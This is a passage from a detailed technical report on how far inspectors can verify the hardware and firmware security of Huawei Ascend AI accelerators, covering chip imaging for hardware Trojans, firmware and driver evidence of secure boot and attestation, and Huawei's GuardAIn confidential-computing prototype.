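| False alarms | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The blue team found every added cell but missed half of the replaced ones at 28 nm. Noisy images were one possible reason, and in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* the team hoped that machine learning would catch the replacements they had missed. Dorschel and colleagues caught them with a simpler method. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, averaged 50 copies of each cell type into a reference to reduce noise, and checked whether another type fitted each cell better than the one in the design file. The method did badly on the 65 nm chip, where bright specks in the images looked like vias.

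Puschner's red team chose its replacements at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would look for cells that resemble each other. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, scoring them from 0 (no vias in common) to 1 (identical). Five pairs in the 28 nm library scored 1, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. Nearly all of these pairs are logical opposites, such as an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. In a 28 nm layout of a small processor core, swapping two such cells for their opposites made the core treat every program as fully privileged, though the altered core was never manufactured.

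Sharper images would help only in part. The mean similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nm, even after averaging had removed most of the noise. Dorschel and colleagues expect similarity to keep rising at smaller sizes, but they tested only one library at 28 nm and nothing newer, so this is a guess for a 7 nm Ascend.

Look-alike cells complicate netlist extraction even when nobody has tampered with the chip. The 28 nm chip has 5,379 copies of one XOR cell (output 1 if its two inputs differ) and 348 copies of an XNOR cell (output 1 if they match) with the same via pattern. An analyst without a design file would have to use another layer or infer what the surrounding circuit does to tell them apart. The lowest metal layer is unlikely to help, since the contacts are in the same places. Mistaking one cell for the other inverts a signal in the netlist, which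 reverses the analyst's conclusion if the error is in the circuit that decides whether to accept firmware.

A designer can remove the ambiguity by leaving out the cell types in the identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues rebuilt their 28 nm core without those nine types, its area grew by only 0.013 percent. Huawei could do the same if it wanted foreigners to be able to inspect its chips.

### Changes below the wiring

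An attacker can also insert a Trojan without changing the layout. Becker (2013) presented one that changes the doping of existing transistors. Reversing the doping of a region can leave a transistor permanently on or off without moving any wire or contact. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* reports that Becker's team applied the method to Intel's design for a random-number generator and to a circuit hardened against attackers who measure its power use. The team claimed that the change would go undetected under detailed optical inspection and in comparison with a known good chip. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice.

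About a year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) refuted the claim that imaging would miss the change. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, they took a test chip built on the same principle, removed its layers down to the contacts, and photographed it with an electron microscope. They could distinguish all four combinations of doping because regions with different doping charge up differently under the beam. However, the contact layer can need up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) described detection as possible in theory but extremely difficult for large designs on advanced processes. Dorschel and colleagues likewise excluded doping-sensitive imaging of a whole die from their study because it was too costly. So a verifier could check a suspicious random-number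 generator this way, but probably not an entire accelerator.

### Working without the original design

All the scores in the table depend on a design file. The blue team knew the intended position and type of each cell, so its software only had to find disagreements. An outside analyst of an Ascend has no such file and must work out from the images what every cell is and what the whole circuit is for. The published detection rates are little evidence of how well an analyst could do this.

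One substitute is a second chip, and researchers have compared chips with one another. Finding different circuits in two 910Cs would be important to a verifier, but the comparison would miss anything both units share. Becker's slides raise this problem with the question "How to get it?", which refers to the "golden model", or trusted reference chip.

TSMC's layout files for the 910B, if they still exist, would put a government in nearly the same position as the blue team, able to check whether a die matches the design Huawei sent to the foundry. Puschner and Dorschel both assume that the original design is trustworthy and that someone tampers with it on the way to the factory or inside it. A verifier also has to consider that Huawei itself may have designed the chip to misreport, and a perfect match with Huawei's file wouldn't rule that out.

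### X-rays and infrared light

An electron microscope images only the surface, so imaging a lower layer requires removing the layers above it. X-rays pass through the whole die, but no X-ray lens is good enough for features this small, so researchers use ptychography. They move the sample through the beam in small overlapping steps, record how it scatters the X-rays at each step, and reconstruct the image by computer.

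The leading group works at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, which operates a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The group reached a resolution of about 15 nm in 2017. One of its early samples came from a shop-bought 22 nm chip whose design the researchers did not know, and according to the trade magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* they could follow the wiring down to the transistors. In 2024 the group reached 4 nm on a commercial 7 nm chip. The institute's *New X-ray world record* explains that the team split each exposure into many short ones and used them to correct for a wobble in the beam. The team had to cut the sample, which was less than 5 micrometres across, out of the chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) put the data collection at 40 hours and said that a synchrotron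 upgrade could in theory reduce it to one. The group's own paper, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), says that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection.

A variant of the technique tilts the chip in the beam, so researchers can mount the whole chip without cutting it and image any spot they choose, as Electronic Device Failure Analysis describes. The resolution was 18.9 nm on a 16 nm chip. *LamNI*, which describes the instrument, gives its largest scan area as 12 by 12 millimetres, so the Ascend 910's compute die would not fit in one scan.

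*Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits Using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2024) describes an X-ray microscope that fits in an ordinary laboratory. It resolved 160 nm features on a 130 nm chip, which is far too coarse for an Ascend. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* (2026) used electrons to image prototype transistors in atomic detail. That helps process engineers, but imaging a single transistor doesn't reveal the circuit it belongs to.

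Infrared inspection is much cheaper and keeps the chip intact. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, and Huang found that an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can photograph a chip through its back at 1,070 nm. The method works on chips already soldered to a board if the back of the silicon is exposed. Its resolution is about a micrometre, so it can show memory blocks but not single logic gates, which are about 0.8 micrometres tall in a 28 nm process. Huang estimates that even in a process below 10 nm, one could measure a RAM block to within a few rows or columns. He also says electron microscopes can't detect doping changes, but Sugawara's images show them.

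Huang admits that in a closed design "we don't know what we're looking at, or what we're looking for". A verifier could still use infrared imaging to look for differences between units. If SMIC redid the 910B's layout, the memory blocks probably moved. Technicians could then remove the coolers and any lids and use a camera to sort hundreds of cards into TSMC and SMIC versions. Nobody seems to have published such a survey, and it would miss differences in fuse settings and small changes to the logic.

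### What a full 7 nm die would cost

Published imaging speeds allow a rough estimate of how long a complete accelerator die would take to image. The Ascend 910's compute die measures 456 square millimetres, and Puschner and colleagues imaged 0.962 square millimetres at 28 nm in 36 hours.

1. The die is 456 / 0.962 = 474 times as large, so at the same speed one layer takes 474 × 36 = about 17,100 hours, or just under 2 years on one microscope.
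2. Features at 7 nm are smaller. A standard cell is about 240 nm tall, against 800 nm at 28 nm. If the pixels have to shrink in proportion, there are (800 / 240)² = 11 times as many, which makes about 22 years.
3. A netlist also needs the wiring. Assume 13 metal layers, each with a sixteenth as many images as the contact layer, the most favourable case that Sugawara's figure allows. They add 13/16, for a total of about 39 microscope-years.

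The number of images depends on the pixel size. At 5 nm per pixel, the spacing between neighbouring fins would span about seven pixels. Each layer of the die would then take 18 trillion pixels, or 1.1 million images of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels before any overlap. Including the wiring, on the same assumptions, brings the total to about 2 million images.

These figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If every metal layer needed as many images as the contacts, the total would be about 300 microscope-years. If the 28 nm pixel size were good enough, it would be about 3.5 microscope-years. The speed is also uncertain, because the 40 nm chip took longer per square millimetre than the 28 nm one, which suggests the microscope's settings mattered as much as the process. Commercial laboratories have faster instruments, some with many beams, and can run several at once. The 910 also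 has 32 copies of its DaVinci core, so an analyst who only wants a netlist could image one and assume the rest are the same.

Imaging the chip probably requires at least two samples, one for imaging the transistors from the back and one for removing the wiring from the front. Keeping a die this large flat while removing a dozen layers is difficult, so a laboratory would want several spares.

Someone also has to check the false alarms. Even with a design file, Dorschel's 91 false alarms would become about 43,000 (474 × 91) if a 7 nm die had only as many cells per square millimetre as the 28 nm chip, and more if it had more cells.

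X-rays are slower still at published speeds. *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* gives two days to image the circle 40 micrometres wide (0.00126 square millimetres) at 18.9 nm. The 910's die would need about 363,000 such scans, which would take 2,000 years. According to the magazine, the synchrotron's upgrade was expected to provide 40 times as much usable light, which would cut this to 50 years, and further improvements might eventually make imaging 10,000 times as fast as it was before the upgrade, cutting it to about 73 days. A team at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States scanned 25 by 93 micrometres of a 16 nm chip in 12.5 hours, according to *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*. At that speed, scanning the 910's die would take about 280 years, and conventional reconstruction took another 362 hours per scan on eight graphics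 processors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, reportedly set its RAVEN programme a target of imaging all layers of one square centimetre of a 10 nm chip in 25 days. At that speed, the 910's die would take about 114 days.

A verifier interested only in security could skip most of the die. On the same assumptions as the 39-year estimate, imaging 5 square millimetres would take one microscope about five months, and 1 square millimetre about a month. The difficulty is knowing which region to image. Infrared pictures would show the candidate memory blocks, but the verifier would have to use the wiring around each small ROM to work out which one the chip starts from.

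## What drivers, firmware packages and management tools reveal

Imaging a whole accelerator die could take decades of microscope time. The software that controls the chip is much easier to get, because a vendor has to give its customers a driver, firmware updates and card management tools, and much of this also reaches outsiders. Ascend's software contains more hints about security features than the public teardown summaries do, but most are just names of functions and settings.

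### What anyone can download

Ascend software comes in three packages. *快速安装/升级/卸载CANN/Ascend配套软件包*, a Chinese developer's installation guide, explains that the firmware package contains the operating system that runs on the chip and the software that controls its power supply. The driver package runs on the server and manages the chip. The third package, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), contains the libraries that programmers use to run models. Customers must apply to download Huawei's commercial edition, but anyone can download the community edition. The guide uses community-edition firmware for the Atlas 800 training server, which contains the original Ascend 910, so an outsider could get firmware for at least one data-centre Ascend chip without Huawei's approval.

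How much a firmware file reveals depends on whether the vendor encrypted it. An analyst can run an unencrypted file through a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, and look for a routine that checks signatures, the public key it uses, and the messages it prints when a check fails. An encrypted file looks like random data, apart from a short header that may give the signer and version. Compressed files look random too, so the analyst has to rule out common compression formats before concluding that a file is encrypted. Checking for encryption needs no hardware, but an analyst would have to repeat it for each chip and release, since a vendor can start encrypting at any time.

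Readable code can even show that a security check is missing. In *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined the neural processing unit (NPU) in Samsung phones, a small AI accelerator inside the phone's main chip. The phone's driver copied the firmware into memory and started the NPU's control processor without any signature check. The team could tell because they could read both the driver and the firmware. On a chip that starts from its own boot ROM, part of the startup sequence runs in code that outsiders don't have.

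Firmware files could also help a verifier who receives an attestation report. Nvidia supplies the reference hashes for its GPUs. A verifier might compute the reference hashes for an Ascend from the published packages, if the chip hashes the firmware in the form Huawei distributes.

### What host code cannot show

An analyst who reads the driver's source learns which requests the accelerator is supposed to accept and what its answers look like.

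A typical example is a function in *devdrv manager adapter*, a file from Huawei's driver, that reports the chip's version. It checks that the caller has given a valid device number and enough memory for the answer, then passes the query to a lower layer of the driver. An analyst learns that the query exists but not how the chip produces the answer. A compile-time switch also lets Huawei build drivers without the function's contents, so finding a function in the source doesn't prove that the driver for a particular chip contains a working version.

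Secure boot is even harder to observe from the host. If the driver sends the chip a new firmware file and gets an error, the signature may be bad, but the version may also be too old or the file may be for another model. If the chip accepts the file, the host still can't tell whether the boot ROM will check it again at the next power-on. Nvidia's driver leaves the same gap, since its documentation doesn't specify what the H100 checks the firmware key against.

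Error names can mislead. The older Ascend management interface has an error code called `DCMI_ERR_CODE_SECURE_FUN_FAIL`, which sounds like a failed security check. It may well mean only that a memory-copying function failed, since C programmers often call versions of these functions that check buffer sizes "secure functions".

A further problem for verifiers is that the chip's owner controls the host. Huawei's *Software and Hardware Compatibility Test* documents a command that reports the driver, firmware and microcontroller versions. An owner could alter the tool, or the driver beneath it, to print whatever an inspector expects, and public source code makes this easier. Inspectors can therefore place little trust in unsigned output, though it is still useful to buyers checking their own machines.

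### The Ascend driver repository

Huawei opened the source code of its Ascend driver in December 2025. In March 2026 it added support for the plug-in card version of a chip it calls A5, apparently its name for the Ascend 950 generation. The repository's overview page, CANN's *driver* (2025), divides the code into three layers:

- The DaVinci Card Management Interface (DCMI) contains the functions that administrators' tools call.
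- The HAL layer contains libraries for sharing memory with the chip, exchanging messages with it, scheduling tasks, collecting logs and exporting diagnostic information from it.
- The SDK-driver layer seems to be the part that runs inside the Linux kernel. It handles interrupts, memory, faults and virtual machines, and it can divide one chip among several users.

With all three layers, an outsider should be able to trace a management request from the tool that issues it to the message sent to the chip. Comparing the code from before and after March 2026 should also isolate much of what Huawei wrote specifically for the A5, including any new security requests.

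The overview page lists no source code for the firmware. The chip's own operating system, its early boot stages and its boot ROM remain closed, as does the code of any security processor. Any signature check at power-on would be in this closed code.

One directory in the HAL layer, `verify_tool`, concerns firmware checks. The overview describes it as a "Device-side image verification tool". In Huawei's vocabulary the device is the accelerator, and an image is a firmware or operating-system file. The description could mean that the tool runs on the accelerator, or that it runs on the host and checks images on their way to the accelerator. The surrounding directories hold libraries and tools for the host, which is slight evidence that this tool runs there too. If it does, an owner with administrator rights could skip the check. If it runs on the accelerator, an earlier boot stage must have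 loaded it, and its result is only as reliable as the check on that stage. The tool's source should show where it runs and which key it uses, but not what the boot ROM does beforehand.

### Security functions in the management interface

Huawei's *dsmi common interface* (2025), a file from the same driver, defines the constants and data formats that programs use to manage an Ascend device. It lists 40 types of component, apparently for use in firmware upgrades. Several have names associated with secure start-up:

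- HBOOT1 and HBOOT2 are presumably successive boot stages. HBOOT1 has an A and a B copy.
- ATF probably stands for Arm Trusted Firmware, standard early start-up code for Arm processors.
- TEE normally stands for trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that runs sensitive code.
- HSM normally stands for hardware security module, a separate circuit that stores keys and does cryptography.

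The list also includes a kernel and a root file system. Another constant sets the number of Arm cores, which Huawei calls "Taishan" cores, at 16, the same number as on the Ascend 910's compute die. An Ascend chip of this kind probably starts a complete operating system in several stages, as a small server does, and Huawei could have placed a signature check at each stage.

However, the file also covers products outside data centres. It contains settings for cameras, for the CAN bus that links a car's electronics, and for a "safety island", a separate processor common in automotive chips. Automotive chips often contain hardware security modules (HSMs) too. The HSM entry is therefore evidence that some Huawei chip has one, but the 910C may not.

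Other definitions suggest that something checks signatures. One type lists `SECURE_BOOT` next to `ROOTFS_CMS`. CMS is a standard format for signed data, so `ROOTFS_CMS` probably refers to a signature on the root file system. The upgrade commands include one for verifying firmware and two for reading a certificate revocation list, which names certificates that are no longer valid, one from a "public area" and the other from a local image. Another set of constants distinguishes revocation for the chip from updates to revocation lists. Revocation is pointless unless something checks signatures, so these commands are better evidence of a check than the words "secure boot". However, the check may happen only during an upgrade, in software that the owner could replace.

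The file also defines whose signatures the chip accepts. A setting of 1 accepts only the vendor's signature, 2 only the user's and 4 only the community's. The other values are sums, so 3 accepts the vendor's or the user's, and 7 accepts any of the three. The value 0 means "disabled", so the chip could accept either unsigned code or no custom code at all. The setting probably governs programs that customers write for the chip rather than firmware, because the command's name contains `CUST_SIGN` and another command refers to custom operators (the mathematical routines that run on the cores). If it did govern firmware, an owner could make an Ascend run firmware that Huawei had never approved. Even if it governs only customers' programs, a verifier would need to know whether those programs could interfere with what the chip reports about itself.

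### Attestation on the Ascend 950

Huawei redesigned the management interface for the 950, and earlier chips keep the old one. *Interface List* gives the functions for the Atlas 350, a card that uses the 950. *List of all items* indexes a Rust translation of the older interface. One of its constants refers to the 910B, so it covers at least that generation. The table compares the functions that matter most to a verifier.

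| Function | Older interface | Ascend 950 interface |
|---|---|---|
| Read the start-up stage | yes | yes |
| Read the die's identifier | yes | yes |
| Read component versions | yes | yes |
| Revoke security credentials | yes | yes |
| Read attestation evidence | not listed | yes |
| Read an attestation certificate | not listed | yes |
| Encrypt data with a Chinese standard cipher | yes | not listed |
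| Read the date of first power-on | yes | not listed |

The two attestation functions are the most important clue in Huawei's published software. They are good evidence that Huawei designed the 950 to let a host request signed evidence from it and a certificate for checking the signature. But the names alone aren't enough to tell which firmware the evidence covers, whether the caller can supply a random challenge, or who issues the certificate. The firmware on cards in use may not answer these requests yet, as with the H100's confidential-computing mode in its first months.

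The older interface is modest evidence that hosts could not request attestation from the 910B, though Huawei may have added the functions after the snapshot captured in the Rust index. The index does include structures for certificates, certificate chains and signing requests, but the certificates probably secure network connections, because the related constants mention TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Moreover, a device sends a signing request to have someone else certify its key. If the owner's own certificate authority can do so, the certificate shows only that the owner vouches for the chip.

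Huawei's constants for the start-up function distinguish a chip that has not initialised from one that is starting its BIOS, starting its operating system, or ready. A chip running forged firmware would go through the same stages, so the function's result does not show whether the firmware is genuine.

The die identifier is made up of five 32-bit numbers, and its 160 bits are more than enough to give every chip its own number. An inspector could use it to count chips and to notice if the same chip turned up at two sites, but only if the chip signed the identifier. Otherwise the host could invent identifiers for chips that don't exist. The date of first power-on would help an inspector check when a chip came into use, but the chip would have to sign that too.

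### Three clues about what Ascend chips enforce

**The eFuse tool.** Huawei's *efuse-tool工具介绍* describes a program that checks and writes eFuses. Its example uses the Atlas 200I DK A2, a developer kit whose firmware package refers to the 310B, a smaller chip than the 910 family. The user checks a field called "hboot2", finds it unwritten, and burns it, which the manual warns is irreversible. Huawei calls hboot2 an "open" field, which implies that the chip has others that users can't write.

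The fuse's name matches the HBOOT2 component in the driver, so it probably affects that boot stage. The user does not supply a key or a hash when burning it. To make the chip trust the owner's key, the owner would have to provide that key somewhere, so the field is more likely a switch or a fixed value built into the tool. It could turn on a signature check or set a minimum firmware version.

The safest conclusion is that at least one chip in the Ascend family has eFuses that its owner can write, and that the fuse shown in Huawei's example kit arrived unwritten. The manual doesn't explain the fuse's purpose, but if it turns on a boot check, the example kit was running without that check. Whatever the fuse does, two kits of the same model can have different settings if only one owner has run the tool. The tool's page doesn't cover the 910 or the 950, so a verifier would have to check whether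 owners of data-centre Ascends have a similar choice.

Huawei Cloud rents out whole servers with Ascend chips. Its *Before You Start* tells customers that NPU firmware comes with the driver, and that anyone who reinstalls either one can install only the current version or a later one.

This looks like the rollback protection in Caliptra, which compares the firmware's version with a number in the fuses. But an installation script could enforce the same rule by comparing two version numbers, or the rule could be a condition of support that nothing enforces. The driver code mentions initial driver and firmware versions that the factory writes to a fixed area of flash memory, which suggests a possible mechanism between fuses and a script. Flash is rewritable, so a limit stored there would be weaker than one in fuses unless other hardware protected it.

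The driver code also distinguishes a main boot area from a backup one. If an update replaces only the main copy, an older version could remain in the backup, and a version check made only at installation wouldn't stop the chip from booting it. Caliptra avoids this problem by checking the version when the chip loads the firmware.

The Huawei Cloud page therefore shows only that Huawei's supported procedure rules out downgrades. To find out whether the chip itself blocks them, someone with a card could write an older signed release to its flash without Huawei's installer and see whether the card starts.

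Huawei's *Signature Verification* documents the `ascend-cert` command, which takes an installation package, a separate signature file and a revocation list, and reports whether verification succeeded. Huawei therefore signs at least some of its packages and has a way to withdraw trust from a certificate.

But the check runs on the host, when the user asks for it. It protects customers from tampered downloads, though a dishonest owner can skip it. The tool provides no evidence about whether the chip does its own check. The driver's upgrade code is slightly better evidence, because it specifies whether a package's "security information" is at the beginning or the end of the file. If that information includes a signature, the signature seems to be delivered with the firmware, and something closer to the chip could check it.

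The tool could still help a verifier work out which hashes a genuine chip should report. Old packages often survive only on third-party sites, but a valid signature would show that a copy came from Huawei unaltered, and the verifier could then compute the hashes from it.

### What research on Huawei's phones carries over

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design unit, also designs the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones. Komaromy and Szabo presented a study of Kirin boot security, *How To Tame Your Unicorn*, at the Black Hat conference in 2021. On these phones, code in the boot ROM loads the next stage and verifies its signature. Each firmware image carries a chain of three certificates, and the chip holds the hash of the first in write-once memory. Caliptra anchors its firmware keys in much the same way. Komaromy and Szabo found flaws in the early boot stages and reported them to Huawei nearly a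 year before publishing.

TASZK Security Labs, a security research group, described one flaw in the boot ROM itself. It affects a mode in which the phone receives firmware over USB, possibly for factory programming and repairs. A vendor normally can't replace a boot ROM after manufacture, although it can sometimes block access to a flaw in other ways. Researchers found serious mistakes in the code around the phones' signature check, even though the hash of the key it used was in write-once memory.

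Huawei stopped supporting unlocked bootloaders in 2018 and gradually began encrypting the firmware for most parts of its phone chips. On newer Kirin chips, only the cryptographic hardware can directly access the decryption key, so a copy of the phone's storage doesn't yield readable code. Komaromy and Szabo wrote that this had noticeably affected public research. The newest published work on Huawei's TrustZone, an isolated environment for sensitive code, covered chips from 2016, and the newest on its phone radio software used a handset from the same year. TASZK Security Labs also noted that researchers had recently published far fewer papers on Huawei's devices, although Huawei was the second-largest vendor of Android phones. If Huawei encrypts Ascend firmware in the same way, a lack of published flaws will be weak evidence that the firmware is sound.

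TASZK also published five flaws from 2021 in the driver for Huawei's phone NPU. The driver accepted values from other programs without checking them properly, mismanaged memory, and exposed some of the kernel's internal data. An attacker who reached the driver could exploit the more serious flaws to take control of the phone's operating system. For four of the five, the phone's access rules let only one system process use the driver, so the attacker would have had to compromise that process first.

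Flaws of this kind hardly matter to a verifier, because the owner of an Ascend server already controls its operating system, but they would matter to a cloud company that lets several customers share a machine. The phone flaws don't show that the server driver contains the same mistakes, but its source code is now public, so a researcher can look for them directly.

There are signs that Huawei's phones and Ascend accelerators share some boot code. The phones start on a small Arm Cortex-M3 processor, and their boot ROM loads a stage called xloader. The Ascend driver's component list includes `XLOADER` and `M3FW`, which probably means firmware for an M3 processor. But the list also includes HBOOT1 and HBOOT2, and the eFuse tool uses the name HBOOT2 for the 310B. Some chips covered by the driver interface may therefore start like the phones while others use a newer sequence. The component list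 doesn't show which sequence the 910C or the 950 uses.

The phone research shows that by 2021 HiSilicon had built a boot ROM that checks signatures, with a key hash in write-once memory. So if a later Ascend lacks one, the likely reason is cost, schedule or a decision that customers didn't need it. The flaws found in the phones may not apply to Ascend, because a different boot ROM would have different mistakes and a server card may have no equivalent of USB repair mode.

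### Security advisories as evidence

An advisory about a flaw can be better evidence that a feature exists than the vendor's feature list. To explain the USB flaw, TASZK had to describe normal start-up, in which the boot ROM turns on the chip's cryptographic engine and verifies the next stage. The verifier can use the advisory to answer two of its questions about those phones, whether the check is present and whether Huawei built it soundly.

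Similarly, an advisory about a way around signature checks on a 910C would establish that the chip has them, and the affected versions would show when Huawei fixed the flaw. A vendor's own notice often gives little more than the product, a severity rating and the version that contains the fix. But if the notice names the affected component, it can confirm that the chip has that component, which the shared list in the Ascend driver can't do.

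A verifier should also check the dates of advisories. A fix for a boot stage in rewritable memory protects only the chips whose owners install it, and an owner who wants to exploit the flaw has a reason not to install it. The verifier would then need attestation to learn which version each chip runs.

### Hygon and the other Chinese vendors

Hygon, one of the smaller suppliers, has published a library for verifying attestation reports from its accelerator, the DCU. The library includes *csv_rs/api/dcu/mod.rs*, and companion code defines the request sent to the accelerator for a report. The procedure uses a random challenge and a chain of certificates.

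The code imports HRK, a certificate built into the library and presumably Hygon's root key. If so, a verifier who uses the library unchanged has to trust Hygon, much as users of Nvidia's scheme have to trust Nvidia.

The Hygon code is stronger evidence than the two function names in the 950's interface because it covers both requesting the report and checking it. But the code runs outside the chip, and the library would accept the report whether the signing key belongs to a dedicated security processor or is within reach of ordinary firmware that the owner could alter.

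Hygon's code also looks for the accelerator's identifier in a directory called `kfd`, the name of AMD's compute driver for Linux. Hygon seems to have built its software on AMD's, and AMD's driver is open source. An analyst could compare Hygon's code with AMD's and focus on what Hygon added, including the attestation request.

The evidence above covers only Huawei and Hygon. The searches behind it did not cover drivers, firmware files, security advisories or independent analyses for Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX or Enflame. The lack of findings about those five companies therefore does not show that they publish nothing or that their chips lack security features.

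An analyst searching these packages would probably find some readable code. The Linux kernel's internal interfaces change between versions, so vendors commonly ship part of a driver as source and compile it on the customer's machine. Huawei's repository has a separate directory for adapting its driver to different kernels. Moore Threads sells the MTT S80 to desktop computer owners, who need a driver they can download. An analyst could search that driver for requests involving certificates, fuses or attestation, and test whether the bundled firmware files are encrypted. As with the card's teardown, the results might not apply to the company's data-centre accelerators.

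## What vendors' technical papers and manuals claim

A function name in a driver shows that somebody planned a feature, while technical papers and manuals explain what the feature does. But they can use the same present tense to describe a product on sale, a laboratory prototype, or an assumption that the rest of the design depends on. The two most detailed documents on Ascend security, both from Huawei, mix these three kinds of description.

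### A research prototype on the Ascend 910

*GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues at Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, gives the fullest public account of how an Ascend chip starts up. They first presented their design in 2024 as Ascend-CC (for confidential computing) and later renamed it GuardAIn. It runs on the original Ascend 910, which they call the 910A.

The design serves three parties that don't trust one another: a company that owns a model, a customer with private data, and a cloud provider that runs the server. The cloud provider controls the host, including the driver, so the team treats the whole host as hostile and trusts only the accelerator. They changed the chip's firmware, the driver and the libraries above it, adding about 2,000 lines of code.

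The model owner and the customer each agree on a secret key with the chip, so the host handles only encrypted data. Four general-purpose Arm cores on the chip decrypt the model and the input, and later encrypt the result. Before decryption, the modified firmware deletes the mappings that let the host reach the accelerator's memory. It restores access only after encrypting the result and overwriting the customer's input with zeros.

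The host could still misuse the chip by giving it the wrong work, for example an extra task that copies the model's weights into the output. The team's answer is task attestation. It relies on message authentication codes (MACs), which are short tags that only someone with the right key can compute:

1. The model owner computes a MAC of each operator (a program for one mathematical step, such as a matrix multiplication), then a MAC of all those tags in order. The customer receives this final tag.
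2. The host loads the encrypted model onto the chip and tells the customer at which memory address each operator starts.
3. The customer uses the key shared with the chip to compute one MAC of the list of addresses and another of the model owner's tag, and sends both to the host.
4. When the host asks the chip to run the model, the chip cuts off the host's memory access. Its task scheduler then recomputes the MAC of the addresses from the tasks actually in the queue, and aborts if the result differs.
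5. The Arm cores decrypt the operators, recompute the other MAC, and decrypt the weights only if it matches.

If the host adds or reorders tasks, the addresses no longer match. If it substitutes a different operator, the tags don't.

The scheme protects a customer from a cloud provider, which limits its use to a verifier who wants to know what work a chip has done. In an inspection, the chip's owner may also be the customer and the model owner. That owner would then hold both keys and could approve any list of tasks. The verifier would need a signed record of the tasks, which the protocol doesn't produce.

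The protection slows a running model very little when inputs are long. It slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 0.028 percent with inputs of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments). A model with 125 million parameters slowed by 16 percent on 50-token inputs but by 0.91 percent on 2,000-token ones.

The larger obstacle is scale, because GuardAIn supports only one tenant at a time and essentially one chip, and a single 910 can't hold a 70-billion-parameter model. Splitting a model across chips would require encrypting the traffic between them. The link between two 910s carries 480 gigabits (60 gigabytes) per second, but the four Arm cores together encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes per second. Dhar and colleagues write that dedicated encryption hardware would be necessary. A verifier worried about large training runs would care most about these multi-chip jobs.

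### What the prototype reveals about ordinary 910s

TechInsights counted 16 Arm-compatible cores on the 910's compute die but did not explain what they do. Dhar and colleagues assign roles to at least five of them. Four do the encryption in GuardAIn, and another, the control processor, runs the chip's firmware and manages its connection to the host.

They also describe a security design much like the one in Caliptra or the H100. The chip has a hardware security module (HSM), and Huawei writes a key into eFuses during manufacture that nobody can extract. At start-up, the control processor checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware. The chip also measures its firmware and sends the signed measurement to the model owner and the customer when they agree on keys.

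It is hard to tell how much of this exists in a chip a customer can buy. In the background description of the 910, the team states as fact that the control processor starts a small Linux system using measured boot. Two sections later, the team lists it as a requirement: "We need a measured boot-equivalent primitive for the NPU". A summary table then lists it as one of GuardAIn's own mechanisms. The 910 may have had measured boot all along, or the team may have added it or assumed it.

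Dhar and colleagues use "measured boot" for a mechanism that accepts only firmware certified by the manufacturer, which is secure boot. Huawei uses the term in its usual sense of recording hashes in *Trusted Boot*, a manual page for its Kunpeng server processors. Dhar and colleagues list secure boot among GuardAIn's features elsewhere, so they may have meant both mechanisms.

The main evidence that the original Ascend 910 has eFuses and an HSM is the GuardAIn paper's claim that its design requires no hardware changes. A firmware update can't add either to a finished chip, so the 910 already has them or the team assumed it did. The team included Huawei employees, who were in a good position to know. The Ascend driver's component list also includes an HSM, though the list covers several kinds of chip. The original 910 therefore probably has an HSM.

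The GuardAIn paper's description of its prototype covers the encryption, the memory lock and the task check. It mentions neither the HSM nor a signed firmware report, so there is little sign that the prototype used either. The team simulated the model owner with a server program that already shared a key with the chip. The published measurements are therefore good evidence that the memory lock and the encryption run on a 910, but weak evidence that GuardAIn's hardware identity works.

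Dhar and colleagues are vaguest about the keys. They call the fused key an unforgeable identity, which implies that every chip has a different key, but they don't explain how Huawei generates it or whether the factory keeps a copy. They also don't explain where the chip stores the value it checks firmware signatures against, or which code starts the control processor.

They then assume that the cloud provider has a system for issuing certificates, so that customers can tell a real chip from an imitation. But the cloud provider is the adversary in their design, and if it issued the certificates, it could certify a key of its own and pose as the accelerator. The assumption would be harmless if Huawei issued them, but then the team would presumably have named Huawei's certificates. The omission is weak evidence that no such certificates were available for the 910.

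The team's remarks about what an unmodified 910 lacks are more convincing, because Huawei employees had little reason to invent weaknesses in Huawei's product, though researchers benefit from having a problem to solve. On an ordinary 910, the host can read the model and data, manages the chip's memory tables, and can inspect the chip's memory with debugging commands. If a verifier ran a measuring program on such a chip, the owner could watch it and probably alter it.

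Dhar and colleagues also accept that a hostile cloud provider could load an older firmware release onto the card. They rely on the signed measurement to expose this, so they apparently didn't count on the 910 to refuse old firmware. That bears on the open question of whether the chip or only the installer enforces Huawei's rule against firmware downgrades, but only for the oldest generation.

### Who can change the firmware

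Dhar and colleagues ran modified firmware on a 910, but their paper doesn't describe how they got the chip to accept it, so it doesn't show that a customer could do the same. Their colleagues at Huawei may have signed the modified code with the normal key. The team may have used development chips, which manufacturers often fuse to accept test keys or skip the signature check. Or ordinary 910s may not enforce signatures at all. Of these possibilities, only the last would let a customer run modified firmware.

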